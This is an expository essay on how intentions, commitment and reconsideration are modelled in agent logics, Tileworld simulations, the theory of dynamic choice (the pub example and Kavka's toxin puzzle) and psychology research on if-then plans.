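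Dynamic preference logic, which Johan van Benthem, Fenrong Liu and others developed in the 2000s, ranks worlds and treats events as operations that rearrange the ranking. A decision can be one of these operations. Suppose someone torn between jobs in Lisbon and Oslo tosses a coin, and it favours Lisbon. She can then move every Lisbon world above every Oslo world, keeping the order within each group. The next morning her highest-ranked worlds are still Lisbon worlds, so she looks for a flat there and doesn't toss the coin again. If the Lisbon job falls through, she can still use her ranking of the Oslo worlds.

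But the new ranking no longer shows what she likes. It puts the worst life in Lisbon above the best life in Oslo, although she still finds the two jobs about equally attractive, as she did before the toss. It also doesn't show how much better the Oslo job would have to become before she should reconsider. A modeller could keep the old ranking for what she likes and add the new one for what she has decided. The new ranking would then function as an intention, and the model would need more than preferences.

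### Intentions with dates

van Zee and colleagues, who described the three household robots, store intentions as a list of dated actions. Each intention is a pair (a, t), where a is an action and t is the time for it, and the agent can intend at most one action for each time. They follow a proposal by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham to think of beliefs and intentions as a database that a separate planner consults and updates.

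Including the time of the action in each intention removes Singh's puzzle about repeated actions. Intending to hum a note at time 1 and intending to hum it again at time 2 are different intentions, even if they have the same purpose.

The agent has two kinds of belief. Strong beliefs are about what is possible or inevitable, whatever the agent decides. Weak beliefs also include everything that follows from its intentions:

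WB(SB, I) = Cn(SB ∪ {do(a)ₜ : (a, t) ∈ I})

An agent's weak beliefs are all the logical consequences (Cn) of its strong beliefs (SB) combined with the assumption that it will carry out every intention on its list (I), where do(a)ₜ means that the agent does a at time t. If Bobby the robot intends to buy food in the morning, it weakly believes that it will have food in the afternoon, and can plan to cook. This suggests a reply to Levi's worry about predicting one's own choices. Bobby can set its weak beliefs aside while it decides whether to buy food, and use them once it has decided.

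An agent that intends an action must believe that the action's effects will follow, but it need not believe that the preconditions will hold, as long as it doesn't believe that they won't. For example, Bobby may plan dinner on the assumption that the guests are coming. If Bobby learns that they aren't, it should drop the dinner and the shopping.

An agent's intentions are coherent if it weakly believes that it can carry all of them out. Checking each intention separately isn't enough, because Bobby, for example, can afford either food or cleaning equipment, but not both. Van Zee and colleagues therefore give preconditions to sequences of actions as well as to single actions.

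They also point out an awkward consequence. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cleaning equipment at time 2, and can pay for both only by robbing a bank at time 1. The two intentions may be coherent, because Bobby can carry out both. But the database may then imply that Bobby will rob a bank, even if it would do anything to avoid that, so Bobby expects to commit a robbery it never intended. This can happen because the coherence test checks only whether a set of intentions is possible, not whether the agent could accept what carrying them out would involve.

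### What each design costs the modeller

Cohen and Levesque's design adds no basic state beyond belief and choice, so its definitions are complicated. Their logic quantifies over sequences of events, and Herzig and Lorini note that some of its assumptions correspond to nothing in the worlds used to interpret its formulas. The design suits a theorist who wants to know whether intention could be made of simpler attitudes, but it suits an engineer less well, because a program can't check whether it has a persistent goal now if that depends on what it does later.

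Rao and Georgeff make the present intention easy to state, but the modeller has to supply a third set of worlds and decide how it relates to the other two. That relation determines whether side effects count as intended, and the one that suits the dentist example doesn't suit the politician example. Rao and Georgeff also leave open whether their logic's axioms are complete, meaning sufficient to prove everything true in all its models.

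Van Zee and colleagues prove that their logic of belief and time is complete, and a program can check in finite time whether any formula in it can be true. But the modeller must use fixed times, actions whose effects are certain, and only one action at a time. Someone who decides in autumn to visit Paris in the spring, but hasn't chosen a weekend, has no date to enter. The database also contains no desires, so it can't show why Bobby wanted to cook.

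All three designs also leave out the limits on thinking that, for Bratman, make intentions useful. The agents in these logics believe every logical consequence of what they believe, so they see at once whether two plans clash, however long the plans are. A modeller who wants an agent to need intentions for Bratman's reason has to limit how much the agent can work out.

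## Setting when an intention is reconsidered

A woman who decides on Monday to see the dentist on Thursday gains little from the decision if she reconsiders it every hour. But if she never reconsiders it, she may turn up at a dental practice that closed on Tuesday. The world changes even if her values stay fixed all week, and deliberation takes time that she could spend acting. A model of an agent that forms intentions therefore needs a rule for when to reconsider them.

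### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Rao and Georgeff add such rules to their logic of time trees and name three kinds of agent after the rules they follow. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes the intention has been achieved. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it stops believing that success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention only while what it intends is still one of its goals.

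They write the rule for blind commitment like this:

INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U BEL(p))

Here p is "the tooth is filled", ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". If the woman intends that her tooth will be filled on every branch she has kept, then whatever happens, she keeps intending it until she believes it has been filled. The condition after U is BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p) for a single-minded agent and BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇p) for an open-minded agent.

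| What the woman learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dentist has filled the tooth | Drops the intention | Drops it | Drops it |
| The tooth is past saving and has to come out | Keeps it | Drops it | Drops it |
| The tooth is sound, so filling it is possible but pointless | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it |

Blind commitment is partly a rule about belief. In Rao and Georgeff's system, agents cannot intend what they believe to be impossible, so the blindly committed woman in the second row can keep her intention only by refusing to believe the dentist.

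Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. They then prove that a blind agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. A single-minded agent will too if it continues to believe that success is possible, as will an open-minded agent if it keeps its goal. If the agent's beliefs are also true, it does succeed. But Rao and Georgeff point out that these proofs don't depend on anything the agent does, the same fault that Singh exposed in Cohen and Levesque's theorem with his story about Helmut Kohl. They therefore also prove that a single-minded agent that does only what it intends will come to believe it has succeeded, provided it still believes after each action that success is possible.

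These rules determine which conditions may end an intention, but not how often the agent should check them. If an open-minded agent worked out every minute whether the filling was still worth having, deciding to get it would not save the agent any thought.

### Filtering new options

In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack published a design for an agent that avoids most of this checking. Cariani (2024) describes how it works in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*. The agent stores its intentions as partial plans. A filter discards new options that are incompatible with those plans, so the agent spends no time weighing them. A second mechanism, the filter override, looks for incompatible options that are worth considering anyway and passes them on to deliberation.

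In Cariani's example, someone has bought train tickets and booked a hotel for a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical. Then a favourite artist announces a show in the Washington area. The filter would normally discard the show because it clashes with the trip, but the override lets it through. The traveller compares the two and may still choose the musical. If he chooses the show, he has to revise the rest of his plan by cancelling the hotel and selling his theatre ticket.

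The override has to take much less effort than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. Suppose the traveller hears of 40 rival events before his trip and needs half an hour to weigh each one properly. Weighing them all would take 20 hours. If he first checks whether a favourite artist is performing, and weighs only the two events where one is, the whole process takes about an hour. But he may miss a concert he would have preferred to the musical because he has never heard of the performer.

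Cariani argues that mistakes of this kind are unavoidable. If the override let through only options that the agent would choose, deliberation would be redundant. He also accepts that an agent for which deliberation is easy enough doesn't need a filter. Bratman, Israel and Pollack left open what should trigger the override, and most later work in the same tradition either doesn't address this or drops the override.

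### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

How much an agent should filter probably depends on its environment. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulation for studying this. A robot moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes to score points, while objects appear and disappear unpredictably, including while the robot is thinking. Experimenters can vary both how the robot reasons and how fast the world changes.

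Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simpler version of Tileworld in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. Simari and Parsons, who later used the same version in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, say that it has no tiles and that the agent scores just by reaching a hole. The agent always knows where the holes are, without any effort, and plans a route to one hole at a time. Kinny and Georgeff measured the agent's effectiveness as the share of available points it scored. They compared a bold agent, which carried out its whole plan before making another, with a cautious agent, which replanned after every step, and a third agent, which replanned after every four steps. They varied how long planning took and how fast the world changed.

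A trip to a hole eight steps away shows what each agent gains and loses. Each step takes one unit of time.

| Agent | Plans made | Time if a plan takes 2 units | Time if planning is free | Steps wasted if the hole vanishes after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Four-step | 2 | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Cautious | 8 | 24 | 8 | 0 |

In the simulations, bold agents did best when planning was slow. Cautious agents caught up when planning was quick and the world changed fast, because holes often vanished while bold agents were on their way to them. Kinny and Georgeff then let bold agents make a new plan whenever their target vanished, and these agents did best throughout.

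That change is roughly the step from blind to single-minded commitment. The plain bold agent keeps walking towards an empty square, while the improved one stops as soon as success is impossible. Hobbes's man, who deliberates until he acts, is most like the cautious agent, and he would do badly wherever thinking is slow. However, the simulation makes the bold agent's improvement look easier than it would usually be, because the agent notices immediately and without any effort that its hole has gone. The woman with the bad tooth has to telephone the surgery to find out whether it is still open.

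The simplified world also gave the agent little to think about, since every goal was a hole to visit. Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* replicated the experiment in a richer world, where holes and tiles had shapes and the agent scored more for filling a hole with matching tiles. The agent also had to build stockpiles and refuel, and it burned fuel faster the more tiles it carried. Pollack varied the strength of the filter instead of the number of steps between plans. The most committed agent rarely reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it noticed. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 world speeds, with 51 runs for each combination.

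The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every speed. The difference was modest, and not statistically significant at the slowest or fastest speed. Increasing an agent's commitment improved its score only within a middle range of commitment levels.

As the world sped up, the advantage of commitment grew, reached a peak and then shrank. Pollack attributes this to two effects. In a slow world, few new options arrive and the agent has time to consider them all, so the filter saves little. In a faster world, the filter saves more, but the agent can complete a smaller share of its possible tasks, so each good option it filters out is a greater loss. At the highest speed, every agent failed at nearly all its tasks.

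### Deliberating exactly when it would change the intention

Michael Wooldridge and Simon Parsons proposed a formal standard for judging such policies. As Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999) summarise it in *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, an agent is optimal if it deliberates whenever this will change its intentions and otherwise acts without deliberating.

Parsons and colleagues also describe a simulated robot called Milou that makes the first of these mistakes. Milou has to fetch potato crisps from rooms A and B in a factory and take them to a laboratory. It sets out for room A, which is nearer, and finds the main door closed. The only other way in is through a cluttered corridor. Its navigation system rates how adequate the current route is from 0 to 1, and the rating falls to 0.2. This prompts Milou to deliberate, and it decides to visit room B first. When it returns from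 room B, the door is still closed, and the low rating prompts it to deliberate again. This time it has no alternative, so it keeps its intention and takes the corridor.

By Wooldridge and Parsons's standard, Milou was right to deliberate the first time and wrong the second, because the second deliberation changed nothing. But Milou could find that out only by looking for an alternative, which is part of deliberating, so an agent can't apply the standard directly. An observer who knows how each deliberation would have turned out can use the standard afterwards to score the agent's policy.

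The standard, as Parsons and colleagues state it, also treats all changes of intention alike. If an hour's thought would lead the woman to move her nine o'clock appointment to ten past nine, which suits her very slightly better, then by this standard she should spend the hour. She should not do so under Russell and Wefald's rule, which subtracts the value of the time spent thinking.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, turn that rule into a policy that an agent can follow. Their agent estimates the value of deliberating from how often things change. In the simplified Tileworld, it carries on towards its hole as long as

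distance to the intended hole < average distance to a square / expected number of new holes

and otherwise deliberates. If its hole is 5 steps away, the average distance is 10 and it expects that one hole has appeared since it last deliberated, it carries on, because 5 is less than 10. If it expects three new holes, the right-hand side is about 3.3 and it deliberates, since one of them may well be closer.

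Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold and a cautious one on a 20-by-20 grid. When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one in worlds that changed slowly and lost to it in worlds that changed fast, and the adaptive agent beat both at every speed. When planning was slow, the adaptive agent scored about as well as the bold one but made far fewer moves.

Schut and Wooldridge told the adaptive agent how often holes appear, an advantage few agents have in practice. Its rule also leaves out the time that planning takes, although their general theory includes it. This may explain why the agent became less committed as planning got slower, when Kinny and Georgeff's results suggest that it should have become bolder. Schut and Wooldridge instead say that more happens while the agent is planning, so it has more reason to plan again.

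### Comparison with optimal policies

These experiments rank agents against one another, but they don't show how far the best agent falls short of what is possible. Simari and Parsons tried to find out by computing an optimal policy for the simplified Tileworld. An optimal policy is a table that gives the best action for every possible situation. An agent that follows one doesn't need intentions, because at each step it looks up the action for its current situation, regardless of what it did before.

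The difficulty is the size of the table. A grid with n squares on each side has n² positions for the agent, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so there are n² × 2^(n²) situations. A 4 by 4 grid has about a million, a 5 by 5 grid has 839 million, and a 7 by 7 grid has more than 10¹⁶. Simari and Parsons judged that direct calculation was feasible only up to 4 by 4 or perhaps 5 by 5.

For larger grids they used approximations. One policy used only the three nearest holes. Another combined four overlapping 4-by-4 grids into a window that moved with the agent and let it see three squares in each direction. On a 7-by-7 grid, the best approximate policy did better than Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent, even when that agent's planning took no time. On a 20-by-20 grid, the adaptive agent did far better in slow worlds and at least as well in the others, although its planning now took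 time.

Simari and Parsons call these results preliminary and their approximations crude. The results on the larger grid don't show that intentions beat policies in general, and a better approximation might reverse them. But the comparison supports Bratman's view of what intentions are for. An agent is better off without intentions if it can work out in advance what to do in every situation. Otherwise, it may do better by choosing one hole and heading for it.

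### Whether commitment is irrational

A committed agent sometimes sticks to a plan that it would have dropped if it had reconsidered. In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, Singh (1991) concludes that the idea of commitment has some irrationality built into it. He still defends commitment for agents that can't think fast enough to keep up with events. Such an agent will miss some opportunities, but it avoids being swamped by deliberation and can think carefully once in a while, which is often better than always thinking hastily.

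The Tileworld results fit this defence. Commitment helped most when planning was slow, and when planning took no time, the cautious agent did better than the bold one in worlds that changed quickly. But the defence covers only opportunities that the agent hasn't examined. If the traveller has already compared the Washington show with his musical and found the show better, even after allowing for the trouble of changing his plans, he has already used the time he would have saved by not thinking, so his limited resources give him no reason to stick to New York.

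Singh also argues that Cohen and Levesque's account can't use this defence. He finds their conditions for dropping an intention too strict for a man who intends to go to Mars and gives up when he realises what the training would put him through. The man still wants to be in the history books as a pioneer, so he can't drop the intention on the ground that his reason for it has lapsed. One could relax the account by saying that an agent should keep an intention for as long as it is worth keeping. Singh objects that this is a tautology, and that an agent following it would have no use for the intention, because it would have to judge at every moment whether the intention was still worth keeping.

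Singh proposes measuring commitment by the effort the agent is willing to spend. The agent sets this amount when it forms the intention, according to how much it expects to gain, and needn't reconsider until it has spent well over that amount or run out of methods within its means. Suppose that being at the airport by six is worth 100 to a traveller. He spends 10 waiting for a taxi, 10 walking to a busier street and 50 on hiring a car. The total is only 70, so he never reconsiders whether the trip is worth it. Singh mentions hijacking a bus as a case of over-commitment. If that would take 1,000 units of effort, it would put the traveller far over his limit, and he would have to reconsider.

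Under Singh's rule, going over the limit only makes the traveller reconsider, so past costs don't decide what he does next. If he has spent 110 and the terminal is across the road, he can renew his commitment and cross, as he obviously should. The limit is useful because adding up what he has spent is much easier than working out again what to do.

Singh derives from his model that a rational agent should not be more committed to its means than to its ends. This counts against a kind of agent that Rao and Georgeff call particularly interesting, one that is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. If the woman were such an agent and had decided to take a taxi to the dentist, she could learn that her tooth was sound, give up the filling and still take the taxi.

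### Explicit conditions for persisting and ending

Instead of setting one level of commitment for the whole agent, a designer can attach conditions to each plan or intention. Kinny and Georgeff's improved bold agent already did a simple version of this, continuing only as long as its target existed. Schut and Wooldridge mention a method that Manuela Veloso, Pollack and Michael Cox published in 1998, in which the agent monitors the features of the world that its current plan depends on and plans again if one of them changes. The woman with the bad tooth might monitor whether the surgery is open and the dentist is well. However, someone has to work out which features matter for each kind of task.

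Cariani objects that the existing proposals are either too closely tied to one task or take too much computation. He suggests a more general condition, that an agent should reconsider an intention whenever it can tell with almost no effort that an incompatible option is valuable enough in one respect. The traveller can easily see who is performing in Washington, so a favourite performer is enough reason to reconsider, regardless of the ticket prices or the quality of the seats.

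Such a rule will sometimes make the agent waste a round of deliberation on an option that is excellent in one respect and hopeless in the others. A more serious problem is that the agent would never consider an option that is fairly good in every respect but outstanding in none, even though it may be the best overall. Lowering the thresholds would make the agent consider that option, along with many that aren't worth its time.

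Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, considers AI assistants that stay with a person all day and decide for themselves when to act. An assistant's standing intentions can lie dormant, become active, be put off or be revised. In Ferreira's example, an assistant receives a critical warning from its user's workplace, a health alert because the user hasn't moved for hours, and a burst of messages about a school event. It should report the warning at once, hold the health alert until there is a pause, and summarise the messages later. If the messages had been about an injured child, they would have come first. The assistant can put off acting on an intention without giving it up. The Tileworld agents didn't need this distinction because they had one target at a time.

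The assistant also acts under a mandate, an authorisation that the user can withdraw. In Rao and Georgeff's three rules, an intention ends only because of what the agent believes or wants. But if the user withdraws the mandate, the assistant loses its authority to act for the user even if it still believes that its aim is possible and worthwhile. Cohen and Levesque's logic could express this by making the intention depend on the user's permission. Ferreira's account reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence about how well an assistant could judge which intentions to act on and which to put off.

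## Keeping to a decision after preferences change

An agent's wants can change between deciding and acting even if nothing else does. Suppose a man with an exam in the morning decides at six to go to the pub and leave at nine. At nine he would much rather stay. If the will is only the last appetite before acting, then staying is now his will, and his decision at six was an earlier inclination. On this view he can never be weak-willed, because whatever he does is what he willed.

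The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how each choice in a series can seem well suited to what the agent cares about while the series as a whole serves those concerns badly. One way to judge whether a model should let an earlier decision prevail over a later want is to compare how agents fare with and without that ability.

### Three agents at the pub

At six the man can stay at home or go out. If he goes out, at nine he can leave or stay until closing time. How much he values each of the three outcomes depends on when he is asked.

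| Outcome | Value at six | Value at nine | Agent that ends up there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 5 | 3 | Sophisticated |
| Goes out and leaves at nine | 8 | 6 | Resolute |
| Goes out and stays until closing | 1 | 9 | Myopic |

A myopic agent follows its current preference at each step. At six o'clock its favorite plan is to go out and leave at nine, so it goes out without asking whether it will keep to the plan. At nine o'clock it values staying at 9 and leaving at 6, so it stays. By the values it had at six o'clock, this is the worst outcome.

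A sophisticated agent foresees its later preference and plans around it. It knows that it will stay once it is in the pub, so at six it chooses between staying at home, worth 5, and going out and staying late, worth 1. It stays at home. It would also accept a loss to restrict its later options. If the man could rely on a friend to drag him out at nine, and the embarrassment reduced the value of the evening by 2, going out would be worth 8 − 2 = 6, which is better than 5. According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, the political theorist Jon Elster used Ulysses, preparing to sail past the Sirens, as the model for choices like this.

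The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed the third design in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent goes out and then leaves at nine because that was the plan. If it had been in the pub at nine with no plan, it would have stayed. Unlike the other two agents, it therefore violates separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what still lies ahead.

McClennen's argument for resoluteness is practical. The resolute agent gets 8 by its values at six o'clock and 6 by its values at nine, while the sophisticated agent gets 5 and 3. So the resolute agent does better by both standards, and it doesn't need a friend to drag it out. The argument is strong at six but weaker at nine, when the man can no longer choose to stay at home and can get 9 by ordering another drink.

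McClennen's readers have also understood resoluteness in different ways. On one reading, adopting the plan changes what the man wants, so that at nine he prefers to leave. Hobbes could describe this easily, since the man's last appetite would be an appetite for keeping to his plan. On another reading, the man leaves while still preferring to stay. His preference at nine then doesn't determine what he does, so the model also has to include the plan.

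Few people can count on being resolute. If the man gives himself probability q of leaving at nine, then at six o'clock going out is worth 8q + 1 × (1 − q), or 1 + 7q. This exceeds 5 only if q is more than about 57%. An agent can therefore be sophisticated about how resolute it is, and go out only if it thinks it is likely enough to keep to its plan. Even Levi would allow this prediction, because it concerns a later choice.

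The numbers don't show which set of values ought to count. Suppose a student resolves at eighteen to become a lawyer and finds at twenty-two that she would much rather teach. If she always kept to her plans, she would still become a lawyer. A defence of resoluteness therefore needs a way to tell a temptation from a change of mind.

### Self-control from incentives alone

*Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* points out that decision theory suggests people will always give in to temptation, so we need to explain how they ever resist it. The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains resistance using desire alone. He starts from evidence that a reward's value falls steeply over the first stretch of delay and more gently afterwards.

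Suppose a reward's present value is its full value divided by one plus the delay in days. A man in a pub values staying at 6 tonight and a clear head at 10 tomorrow, which is only 5 now, so he stays. But suppose he faces the same choice every night and takes tonight's choice as a sign of what he will do on the next three nights. Four nights in the pub are worth 6 + 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 12.5 now, and four clear mornings are worth 5 + 3.3 + 2.5 + 2 = 12.8, so he has more incentive to leave than to stay. Ainslie calls the resulting policies personal rules. He compares the man and his later selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat.

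Hobbes could accept all of this, because the man leaves when his appetite for four clear mornings is stronger. The explanation fits smokers and drinkers, who face the same temptation repeatedly. It also explains why the excuse "just this once" is tempting, since it removes tonight from the series. But it applies less well to someone who faces a single exam and doesn't expect to be in this position again.

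### Kavka's toxin

A person can also lose the reason for a decision before acting on it, without any temptation. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check whether she has the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will either be in her account or not by ten in the morning, before she is due to drink.

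Forming the intention is harder than it looks. If she plans to form it and drop it after midnight, she doesn't intend to drink the toxin, and at most intends to intend to. She could give herself a reason to drink it by hiring someone to kill her if she doesn't, but the contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. Nor is she someone who takes pride in never breaking a promise to herself. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters that she will drink it.

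Kavka concludes that intentions are "dispositions to act which are based on reasons to act". If an intention were a command that people gave themselves, someone offered a million dollars to intend to drink a toxin could give the command at midnight and collect the money. But the money gives her a reason only to have the intention, not to drink the toxin, and only a reason to drink it can support the intention. People can't form any intention they want, just as they can't adopt any belief they want.

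Hobbes would have expected this, because he held that the will is never voluntary, and the prospect of a million dollars gives the woman no appetite for the toxin. The puzzle therefore shows a limit to how independent an intention can be of wants. Bobby the household robot could add "drink toxin" to its list of dated actions at midnight and delete it a minute later. But if Bobby has already scheduled the deletion and is planning its afternoon on the assumption that it will be well, the entry doesn't guide its plans or actions, and a good scanner should not count it as an intention.

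Bluffing becomes worthwhile when the scanner is less accurate. Wapner (2024) calculates the value of the offer with a fallible lie detector, and puts the accuracy of current ones at 70% to 80%. At 75%, a woman who only pretends to have the intention has a 25% chance of getting the money, while one who has it and says so has a 75% chance. Having the intention would still earn her half a million dollars more on average than pretending, but she can't form it.

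Kavka says only that people can't intend an act when they have no reason for it and substantial reasons against it. The woman will have no reason to drink, but the man will still have a reason to leave the pub at nine, because he will still have an exam, even if the thought of it moves him less. If the principle required a reason to be the agent's strongest preference at the time, it would rule out ordinary resolutions like his, since he foresees that he will want to stay. Kavka's wording leaves open how weak a reason may become and still support an intention.

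### Following the plan, and regretting it

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that the woman can intend to drink the toxin, because she will have a good reason to drink it. Drinking is part of the best plan open to her. If she is someone who carries out such plans, the scanner will detect the intention and she will be rich.

Gauthier argues that when the time comes to act, she should carry out her plan if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Suppose the money is worth 1,000 to her and the illness reduces that by 10. If she drinks, she ends up with 990, and without the plan she would have had nothing, so she should drink. By the same test, someone whose threat has failed should drop it if carrying it out would leave him worse off than if he had never made it.

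The obvious objection is that the test compares drinking with an option she no longer has. In the afternoon she can drink and have 990 or pour the toxin away and have 1,000. Gauthier could reply that someone who reasons like this never gets the million, which is true but shows only that she would be better off as a different kind of person. Derek Parfit argued that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, but that this doesn't make the later act rational. His distinction seems right here. Gauthier's argument gives a designer a good reason to build an agent that drinks, since the designer settles its dispositions before the offer arrives. It gives weaker support for drinking once the woman already has the money.

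Bratman, whose planning theory treats intentions as a way of settling questions in advance, wanted a view on which the man should leave the pub but the woman need not drink. In a 1998 essay, he proposed that agents consider how they will feel once the plan is over. The man expects to be glad in the morning if he leaves at nine and to regret it if he stays, so he should keep to his plan. The woman should abandon hers because she expects to regret drinking, which would make her ill for the sake of money she already had. The student who would rather teach can also change course if she doesn't expect to regret it.

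Most people would give the same verdicts. But Bratman has to explain why tomorrow's preference should outrank tonight's, when both are the same man's and either may be mistaken. His answer also depends on when the agent looks back. Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan reported in 2006 that regret about indulgence fades over the years, while regret about missed pleasure grows. The man might be glad the next morning that he left early, but wish at sixty that he had spent more evenings with his friends. Bratman's test uses the agent's view at the end of the plan, so it suits studying for an exam better than deciding how to live.

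### Holton on resolutions

So far, the man has wanted to stay when nine o'clock came but has still thought he ought to leave. The philosopher Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), argues that temptation often changes this opinion too, which he calls judgement shift. By nine, the man thinks that he knows the material, that five hours' sleep is plenty and that he hardly ever sees these friends, so he now judges that it would be better to stay.

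This is a serious problem for anyone who equates an intention with a value judgement. On Davidson's account, the man no longer intends to leave, and his last dictate of the understanding, in Hobbes's phrase, is to stay. If he leaves because of what he decided at six, something must have survived a change in both what he wants and what he thinks best.

For Holton, a resolution is what survives a change in preferences. A resolution is an intention that someone forms in order to stand firm against inclinations he expects to feel later, and it includes a further intention not to let those inclinations deflect him. Weakness of will is giving up a resolution too readily. A man who resolves to leave but too readily changes his opinion and stays is therefore weak-willed, even though he is acting on his best judgement.

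A resolution works mainly by preventing reconsideration. If the man asks himself at nine whether to leave, he will use his shifted judgement and decide to stay. He can remind himself of the exam, as long as he doesn't reconsider whether to leave. Not reconsidering helps him because he would reason badly at that point, whereas it helped the Tileworld agents because thinking took time.

Holton believes that keeping a resolution takes effort, and that willpower tires like a muscle. He relied partly on experiments by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and others, in which people who had resisted one temptation gave up sooner on the next task. But when 23 laboratories repeated an experiment of this kind in 2016, they found almost no effect. Holton's account of resolutions doesn't depend on willpower working this way, though he would need another explanation of why keeping them is tiring.

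Critics object that keeping a resolution after one's judgement has turned against it may be mere stubbornness. Suppose a woman has resolved to run every morning and wakes up with a sore knee. The thought that she should rest is the kind of excuse she resolved to ignore, but it may also be correct. She cannot easily tell whether her judgement has been corrupted or improved, because both feel much the same.

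Holton replies that a sensible habit of not reconsidering has exceptions, such as when the resolution no longer serves its purpose. But to check for exceptions, an agent seems to need the very judgement the habit is meant to keep them from using. One way out is to check only for new information that the plan didn't allow for. At six the man could have predicted that by nine he would think five hours' sleep was enough, so he learns nothing when he does think it. If someone tells him that the exam has been postponed, that is new information, and he should reconsider. This check takes almost no effort, like the filter override in Bratman, Israel and Pollack's design.

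This rule makes people less stubborn about their resolutions, but it protects foolish resolutions as firmly as wise ones. Under it, a man who resolves never to speak to his brother again, and foresees that he will soften, has no reason to reconsider when he does, though perhaps he should trust his softer judgement. Whether temptation has distorted someone's judgement depends on which judgement was better, and no rule about when to reconsider can determine that.

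Someone who holds, like Sinhababu, that intentions consist of desires and beliefs can also deny that the man has anything more than these at nine. On this view, if he leaves, his strongest desire was to pass the exam or to keep his word to himself. This reply is hard to refute if, as Davidson feared, only the act shows which desire was strongest. Evidence about what happens between the decision and the act might help to test it.

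### Before and after a decision

In the charity experiment by Maoz and colleagues, people acted as soon as they had decided. Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer had separated deciding from acting in 1987. They interrupted some people who were still choosing between two tests, and others who had chosen and were waiting to begin, and asked what they had been thinking about. Those still choosing reported more thoughts about the merits of the options, while those who had chosen reported more thoughts about how to carry out the task.

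Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2020), in *Changing behavior using the model of action phases*, use this division to explain how people change what they do. In the first phase, a person weighs wishes by how desirable and feasible they are. A decision ends that phase, and the person shifts to a different mindset, concerned with when and how to act. This account fits Bramhall's compass needle analogy better than it fits Hobbes's unbroken run of appetites.

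The result still only modestly supports a separate state. People who have just handed in their choice no longer need to compare the options, so their thoughts would probably turn to the task even if only the stronger desire remained after they decided. The experiment also gave them no reason to change their minds, so it didn't test whether they would keep to their decision.

### How far a change of intention changes behaviour

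Psychologists usually measure intention by asking people how strongly they agree with statements such as "I intend to exercise this week". *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, 2015) describes such an intention as marking the end of deliberation and expressing how committed the person is. In 2002, Paschal Sheeran combined ten earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies. The average correlation between intention and later behaviour was 0.53, so differences in intention accounted for 28% of the differences in behaviour.

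A correlation can't show that the intentions caused the behaviour, because people who already exercise may both intend to exercise and go on doing it. *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore analysed 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or control group and in which the treatment significantly strengthened intentions. On average, the treatments raised intention by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. The typical treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64%.

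So intentions seem to affect behaviour, though behaviour changes much less than intention does. The gap may be larger for exercise. McDermott (2016) contrasts these results with a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, which found a weaker effect on behaviour. Webb and Sheeran may also have overstated the rise in intention, because they selected only experiments that had succeeded in raising it, and some of those successes will have been luck.

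The results of the 47 experiments are consistent with both Hobbes's view and Bratman's. A leaflet about heart disease may strengthen someone's intention to exercise by making exercise seem more desirable, but the desire could account for the change in behaviour. The questionnaires don't separate desire from intention either, because someone who strongly wants to exercise will probably also say that he intends to.

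### If-then plans

Gollwitzer's work on planning comes closer to separating wanting from deciding. An implementation intention, or if-then plan, links a situation to an act, as in "if the clock strikes nine, then I will put on my coat". Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) contrast it with a goal intention, which specifies only the result a person wants. In the typical experiment, all participants have the same goal and only one group adds a plan.

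The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* describes a trial in 2000 with 114 women at an English medical practice, some of whom wrote down when, where and how they would book a cervical screening. Within three months, 92% of the planners had attended, against 69% of the others. All the participants were already highly motivated, and only half of the women the researchers approached took part. A trial with 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 primary found a much smaller difference. Callers asked people when they would vote, where they would come from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8% among those assigned to these calls and 42.9% among those not called, though the callers never reached many of the people on their list.

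The average measured effect of planning when and how to act has fallen as the evidence has grown. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, found an effect of 0.65 standard deviations across 94 tests. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, assembled 642 tests. The Behavioral Scientist reports that their average was 0.36 overall and 0.27 for behaviour alone. Plans worked better when they had an explicit if-then form, when people had rehearsed them and when people were highly motivated.

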